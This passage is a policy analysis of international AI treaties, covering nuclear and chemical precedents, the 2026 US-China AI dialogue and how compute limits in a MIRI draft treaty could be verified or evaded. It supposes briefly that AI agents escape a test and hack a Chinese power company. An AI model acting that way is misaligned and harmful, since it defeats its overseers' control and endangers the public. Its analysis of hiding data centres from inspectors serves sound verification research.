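An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's voting rule and its incentives to join. The protocol bars members from trading in the restricted chemicals with countries that stay out, and a common fund helps poorer members pay for the change. An AI agreement could restrict the trade in chips instead, and could offer members access to well-tested models. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while a developer that gives up its best model has nothing equivalent to sell. Countries also did not expect to gain military power by continuing to use CFCs, as they might with advanced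 AI. An AI treaty would need a way to loosen limits that turned out to be needlessly strict, and states that benefited from those limits might refuse.

### Who would hold the power

A body that could forbid AI training anywhere in the world would control access to an extremely valuable technology, and no voters could remove its directors. If one government came to dominate the body, that government might gain a dangerous monopoly over the technology, even if the body prevented a dangerous AI from being built.

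States have been careful not to create international regulators strong enough to become tyrannical. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they don't divert nuclear material to make bombs. The agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but it can't punish anyone. This largely answers the fear of tyranny but leaves the regulator weak, because any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a response. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either would have little to fear from a similar body if it cheated on an AI agreement.

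The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has achieved a good deal. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine have them. American security guarantees deserve some of the credit. The treaty has also had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

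The strongest parallel between nuclear weapons and AI is that both depend on a scarce physical ingredient. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and hard to hide, and frontier training needs advanced chips, which very few companies can make. But a model's weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied, and a thief can do it in hours. Inspectors can also allow nuclear power while forbidding weapons, because most power stations run on uranium that is far too weakly enriched for a bomb. That distinction is harder to draw for AI, because a model uses the same ability to find flaws in software whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them.

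The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and many of the other members complain that the five have not kept it. An AI treaty that let today's leaders keep their models but stopped everyone else from developing similar ones would create the same grievance from the start. Countries without frontier developers would want something in return for signing, as countries without nuclear weapons did in the 1960s, when they were promised help with civilian nuclear power.

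### How long treaties take

| Instrument | First draft, proposal or start of talks | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | March 1975 | 5 years 8 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
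| Security Council Resolution 1540 | September 2003 | April 2004 | 7 months |

The Montreal Protocol took 25 months, less time than the EU's AI Act, so a treaty need not be slower than a statute. But if the length of task that models can handle kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 76-fold in that time. A treaty written in response to a particular model would arrive too late to affect it and would have to deal with later models instead.

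Two governments can reach an agreement faster than a hundred can. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, but an American president can make some commitments to a foreign government without the Senate. The next president can drop those commitments just as easily, and China would know that. Because the faster route is less durable, it might be sensible to start with an executive agreement and turn it into a treaty later.

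### Criminals who will never sign

Treaties against dangerous weapons deal with criminals, who will never ratify them, by obliging governments to pass and enforce criminal laws. The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention shows why that is useful. In March 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that had failed with anthrax two years earlier, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Japan had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, and making sarin was not in itself a crime there. Japan's parliament banned making it within about a month. The convention, which came into force two years later, requires every member to make such conduct a crime and to control trade in the ingredients most useful for making chemical weapons.

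A law against making sarin lets police act before anyone releases it, but Japanese police had no such law in 1994. Making it a crime to steal a frontier model's weights, or to strip a model's safeguards in order to plan an attack, would help in the same way. Controls on ingredients apply only partly to AI, because a cult has to buy chemicals for every batch, which may make a supplier suspicious, while someone who has downloaded a model never has to obtain it again. A treaty also doesn't help where no government is in control. Islamic State used mustard agent in Syria in 2015, two years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

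Security Council Resolution 1540 goes further because it binds every country, whether or not its government agrees. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed a Pakistani scientist's network for selling nuclear technology. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws to stop those actors from obtaining them, secure dangerous materials and control exports. A committee reviews what governments report, but it cannot impose penalties itself, and compliance is uneven.

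A UN Security Council resolution on AI, modelled on the Council's 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction, could require every state to criminalise the theft of model weights, make large hosting companies identify their customers, and make DNA suppliers screen their orders. The United States and China might both vote for it, because neither gains from well-armed criminals and the resolution would not restrict their own AI race. Whether it worked would depend on its definitions, because most people who download a capable model have an honest use for it, while hardly anyone has one for a nerve agent. Some governments objected in 2004 that the Council was acting as a world legislature without their consent, and they would object again.

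### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Parties to the treaty must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life, and that people affected by a system can challenge it.

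The convention's exemptions remove most of what matters to the frontier race, and a developer could train a model of any size without breaching its duties. Members don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them might interfere with rights or democracy. Public authorities must follow its principles, but each government may choose other "appropriate measures" for private companies. China took no part in the negotiations.

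The United Nations has created two AI bodies that have no power to make rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the 40-member scientific panel that later examined the Hugging Face attack, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at which governments and others meet once a year. The panel assesses evidence but is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. The panel may still matter more than its mandate suggests, because the Montreal Protocol also began with scientists who established a common account of the danger.

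Smaller groups of countries have made agreements that suit their own interests. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The declaration concerns who gets the technology and does little about how fast anyone develops it.

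### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May to start new talks on AI safety. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials saw the talks partly as a way to learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own practices and values into the result and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

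On 20 September, Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a formal AI dialogue and an emergency line. Bessent hoped the dialogue would produce protocols for runaway agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). The two men also lead their countries' trade talks, and Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* places the dialogue within that trade mechanism and reports that its first session has already taken place. This arrangement gives AI safety the attention of people close to both presidents, but either side could also use the dialogue as leverage in a tariff dispute.

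The governments announced the results after Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match almost word for word except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and China calls it AI. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. A treaty would have to define what it covers, and the two governments did not even publish the same name for the subject. In both statements, they promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but neither statement mentions any limits.

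The channel could still prevent a serious mistake. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a government attack, and a quick message with technical details would help. But the channel only works if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications.

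In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He added that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods would help treaty negotiators, who can't set a limit on a capability until they agree how to measure it. But neither country would have to run the tests or hold back a model that failed them.

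Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both versions, the second of which is narrower. An automatic gun that shoots down a drone would break the first but probably not the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every strike.

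No written statement from the talks contained Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI, VOA reports, so nobody can read its terms. China's account said only that the countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A general promise does not specify which military decisions stay with people. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that unless somebody specifies which ones stay with people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's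 advice.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December.

### What a treaty would ask, and why both governments object

Treaty proposals go much further than this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of Europe's threshold, track advanced chips, and restrict research that could make dangerous training cheaper. Companies could keep offering existing models. The limit is far below the computation used for today's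 best models to guard against cheating, but governments would have to give up progress they are counting on.

Trump rejects binding international standards outright. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. Bessent objects on security grounds, telling CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He has also said that the laboratories are responsible for what they build and can slow down whenever they like. They can, but doing so would bring the competitive disadvantage that led Anthropic to drop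 its pledge.

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi instead said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry repeated that the country wants international governance centred on the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In late November, China also joined the Netherlands in calling for international rules on military AI, according to El Balad's report on their joint statement.

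China's stated objection is to restrictions that leave it behind. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative claims an equal right for all countries to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and "technological monopolies" that hold others back. American export controls are the obvious target. Beijing has little reason to accept a slowdown that would preserve an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in training computation, and might suspect that the slowdown was intended to preserve it.

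The effect on each country would therefore depend on the form of the limit. A ceiling at the size of the largest Chinese training runs, about 2 × 10^25 operations in October, would not have constrained Chinese companies at first but would have stopped American companies from using most of their advantage. A rule that required each country to slow down by the same proportion would keep the American lead. Any agreement both could sign would have to fall between the two, perhaps with easier access to chips in return for inspection. That would mean offering to relax export controls just when Congress is trying to write them into law.

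## Whether compliance with an international limit could be verified

Offering China chips in return for inspection makes sense for the United States only if inspectors could detect cheating. China would need the same assurance about American companies. The inspectors' task depends on what the two governments promise. If they agree to limit the computation used to train any model, inspectors have to know about every group of chips large enough to exceed the limit. An agreement only that large data centres will be used as declared would let inspectors concentrate on sites they already know about.

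Checking a known building is much easier than proving that no unknown one exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus more on controlling known facilities than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification would fail first at finding hidden facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the owner of a declared data centre could also keep extra chips in a secret room, or move them during an inspection to an area the inspectors have already seen.

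### What the MIRI draft would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty with exact limits, which makes it useful for testing what inspectors could do. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), measures groups of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses that negotiators would revise.

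| What the draft covers | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Smaller training runs | Above 10^22 operations | Inspectors must approve and may monitor |
| A group of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a registered, monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the register would affect few private individuals. By the draft's calculation, sixteen of these chips would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 of them could pass the ban's threshold of 10^24 in under three hours.

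Governments would have 120 days to find and register their chips. After that, they would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve, in writing, each training run above 10^22 operations. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by the draft's own account. According to one of its appendices, governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but would need until the second year for clusters of 16.

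### How large a hidden data centre has to be

Suppose a government wants to train a model secretly with 10^26 operations in 90 days. It would need about 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second. An H100-class chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, allowing for the time it spends waiting for data, so the government would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts.

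If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the secret data centre shrinks quickly.

| When the secret run takes place | Operations needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

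Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 MW that nobody has tried to hide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The power needed for the secret run would fall below that level after about 16 months. A patient government could get close to that level immediately by spreading the run over a year, which would require only about 7,900 chips and 11 MW.

The 10 MW figure depends mainly on cooling. A data centre of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on such a small building. A 1 MW data centre can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size.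 The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better with methods they don't publish.

The table follows one fixed capability. A government trying to overtake everyone else would still need a large data centre, because the best models of the day would presumably take more computation. Satellites would therefore be better at detecting a secret attempt to build the most capable model than a secret attempt to reach a level that was dangerous two years earlier. If that older level is already dangerous enough to ban, the treaty has a serious problem, which MIRI's low limit only partly solves.

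### Looking for buildings, power and people

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says governments could use satellites to check compliance within a year, although pictures probably can't distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Infrared sensors add some information, since a building full of busy chips may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared as particularly promising for concealed sites, and also suggests monitoring electricity use and checking customs records for the components of large data centres.

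Electricity records show a data centre as a large load that hardly changes between day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Suppose there is one secret data centre and 5,000 other buildings that each use about as much power. If a method flags 90 per cent of secret data centres and 2 per cent of other buildings, inspectors would probably have the secret data centre on their list, along with about 100 other buildings. They would have to visit most of the buildings on the list before accusing anyone, and some of the owners would object.

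Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a government hiding a data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding one underwater would be feasible only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Other countries could also watch the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Disguising a data centre as an industrial building would be much simpler, since chips could arrive in ordinary deliveries and nobody would notice the staff coming and going.

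The staff may be the weakest point in such a plan, because technicians have to install the chips, researchers have to run the training, and any of them might talk. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for checking on other countries, even for clusters of a few dozen chips. They recommend that governments protect whistleblowers, and suggest offering them asylum and money. But a state can choose loyal staff and threaten their families, and the Soviet Union hid its huge biological weapons programme for years. Treaty designers can reasonably count on the threat of whistleblowers to deter private companies, but much less to deter dictatorships.

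Several weak detection methods can combine into a fairly strong one. If satellites, financial records and whistleblowers each had a 40 per cent chance of revealing a site, and the chances were independent, at least one would reveal it 78 per cent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government that is careful about one kind of evidence will probably be careful about the others.

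### Following the chips

Inspectors could avoid much of this searching if they knew where every chip was. New chips would be easier to track than existing ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. Under the MIRI draft, a factory whose chips inspectors could not follow would have to stop making AI chips. China would have to admit inspectors to its growing chip industry, which it has built largely to escape foreign control.

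The chips already sold are a much bigger difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It had identified the buildings housing just 15 per cent of the total, though it had looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for about 30 secret data centres of the size in the example. Many of the chips smuggled into China would also be hard to trace, since their holders have a reason not to disclose them.

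Supporters of a treaty can reply that the problem shrinks with time. Chips usually wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and the operators of a hidden data centre could not easily replace them if inspectors were tracking every new one. Governments could also examine sales records, buy back chips and set traps for smugglers. These measures work better if governments start before they sign a treaty, because every year without a register adds to the number of chips they later have to find.

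A register also needs a way to confirm that chips are still where their owners say. Scher and Thiergart think locating a chip by timing messages is fairly straightforward, but warn that current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent tampering. Inspectors can always count the chips by hand, which is slow but doesn't require trusting the hardware.

### Checking what a declared data centre does

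Once inside a data centre, inspectors have to find out whether its chips are training a forbidden model or doing something permitted, such as answering customers' questions. The MIRI draft lists several methods, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors and cameras are ready now, but they are much better at showing which machines are running than what those machines are computing.

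Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to check the computation itself. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a detailed record of every training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched a declared run. They could also rerun a small part of the training to see whether it gave the recorded result.

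Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company secretly used 5 per cent of the chips in a declared data centre to break the limit, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^60). If it used only 1 per cent, inspectors would have to examine about 300 chips to have the same chance of catching it. These figures assume that the company can't alter the snapshots or swap the chips before inspectors arrive.

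No current chip can help verify compliance securely enough for a treaty between rivals. In 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that developing chip features that could resist covert tampering by a competent state would take two to five years. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress and thought it would still take that long. They hope engineers could then adapt existing chips within another year or two.

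Some researchers would put the monitoring outside the chip. In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblowers. If one layer failed, others might still catch a violation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, even if neither side trusts the other's processors. That would help because American and Chinese companies would hardly trust each other's monitoring chips. Someone would still have to determine from the evidence whether the work was allowed, and the method cannot reveal an undeclared data centre.

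A simpler measure is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a model has traditionally required chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so slow cables would let a company serve customers but prevent it from training. Since Scher and colleagues suggested this method, developers have found ways to train with far less communication, so it is probably less reliable now.

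The draft also assumed, in August 2025, that existing models were not capable enough for their ordinary use to advance AI research very much. That assumption now looks wrong, given METR's finding that Anthropic's AI has greatly sped up the company's own progress. A data centre that trained no models could now help design the next one, so inspectors would have to understand what the models running there were working on. The draft acknowledges that this is much harder to verify than training.

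If every other method failed, inspectors could require the owner to switch the chips off. Inspectors can check that a data centre is using almost no power even if they don't understand its software. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the reliable last resort. But the owner would lose all the income from the data centre, so governments would be reluctant to use it for long.

### Training in many small places

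A developer might evade satellites and stay off registers by splitting one training run among many small sites connected over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates this with sites small enough to escape MIRI's register. Rahman estimates that the hardware needed to exceed MIRI's limit would cost less than $2 million, compared with $31 million for Europe's threshold and $3.8 billion for California's. He works at MIRI, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in its plan.

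The cost rises steeply because widely scattered chips work together inefficiently. In Rahman's simulation, even the $3.8 billion project produced a model only about as good as one trained in a well-organised data centre with 2 × 10^25 operations. He also assumed that the developer could continue for up to two years without being caught and would always have enough good training data. The largest real training run of this kind that he cites used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half of MIRI's limit, so his figures for the largest projects go far beyond anything people have tried. His conclusion about MIRI's limit is much better supported, because reaching that limit takes only about twice the computation of that run.

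Rahman doubts that governments could solve the problem by limiting internet speeds or watching traffic. He has more confidence in chip registers, because training spread across many sites needs more chips for the same result, and somebody has to buy them. A register that counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed makes evasion more expensive. Thousands of small sites also need many people to install and repair the machines, which gives whistleblowers and police more chances to expose the project. These replies are convincing for a frontier-sized project but much less so for one that costs $2 million.

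The MIRI draft would also ban research into such training methods, along with most research that makes training more efficient. If the ban worked, it would stop the secret data centre in the example from shrinking. But a few people with ordinary computers can do useful work on algorithms, and the proposed checks on them are mostly interviews, job monitoring and intelligence gathering. The draft's more verifiable rules therefore depend on this ban, which is the hardest to verify.

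### Company secrets and military sites

Under the MIRI draft, a developer that wanted to train a model using more than 10^22 operations would have to show inspectors all its code and data. The inspectors could not take storage devices away, but they could remember what they read. American and Chinese companies would each fear that the other country's inspectors might pass on a valuable method. The draft acknowledges this risk.

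The draft's own rules would reduce the danger somewhat, because training runs of this size could use only methods from an approved list, so inspectors should rarely see a new one. The methods based on recorded evidence could reduce the danger further if they let a company prove that it had kept within a limit without showing its code. For now, a government can have strong checks only if it accepts some spying.

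Military and intelligence agencies would be even less willing to admit foreign inspectors. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. That makes the agreement easier for governments to accept, but it would also give a state that wanted to cheat a good reason to train its models on a military base. Inspectors could measure the power going in and count the chips without reading anything on them, but they could not easily tell whether a permitted number of chips was analysing radar signals or training a forbidden model. The draft also warns that different rules for different sites might look unfair and weaken the agreement.

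Researchers in the US and China are at least working on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues from the US, China, Britain and elsewhere discuss verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They write that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need further research and testing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US government to speed up work on verification technology, though they aren't sure that slowing AI would be worth the downsides. That seems reasonable, because a government that later wants an agreement can't wait five years for the chips needed to verify it.

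Official talks are much further behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the United States and China can manage now, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Even a working incident channel would not let either side inspect the other's data centres.

### Who could be caught

A large company in a country that supports the agreement would be the easiest to catch. Its government could demand sales records, question its staff and send inspectors without asking another country's permission. The company would also have to hide the project from its accountants and electricity supplier. It would have a great deal to lose if a secret run with 32,000 chips were discovered.

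A government that cheats controls the local police and can keep foreigners out. But other countries would still have a reasonable chance of finding a frontier-sized project today, especially if they had tracked most of the chips since they left the factory. Their chances would fall within a year or two if training kept getting cheaper and nobody lowered the limits or improved detection. Smaller countries would struggle to get enough chips, as long as chip-making countries cooperated.

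Verification would do little against a small group running a copied model. At Mozilla's figure of 64 chips, running Kimi K3 would take about 90 kilowatts. MIRI's draft rules would require the group to register that much computing power, but its electricity use would not stand out, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much. If it ran a smaller model on a single server, it would not have to register. It could also retrain a downloaded model for a week on 16 H100s without reaching the draft's reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues accept that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using" models whose weights are already public. A verified limit on training could stop somebody from building the next dangerous model, which would leave criminals nothing new to copy. Against the models criminals already have, governments would still depend on police work and better defences.
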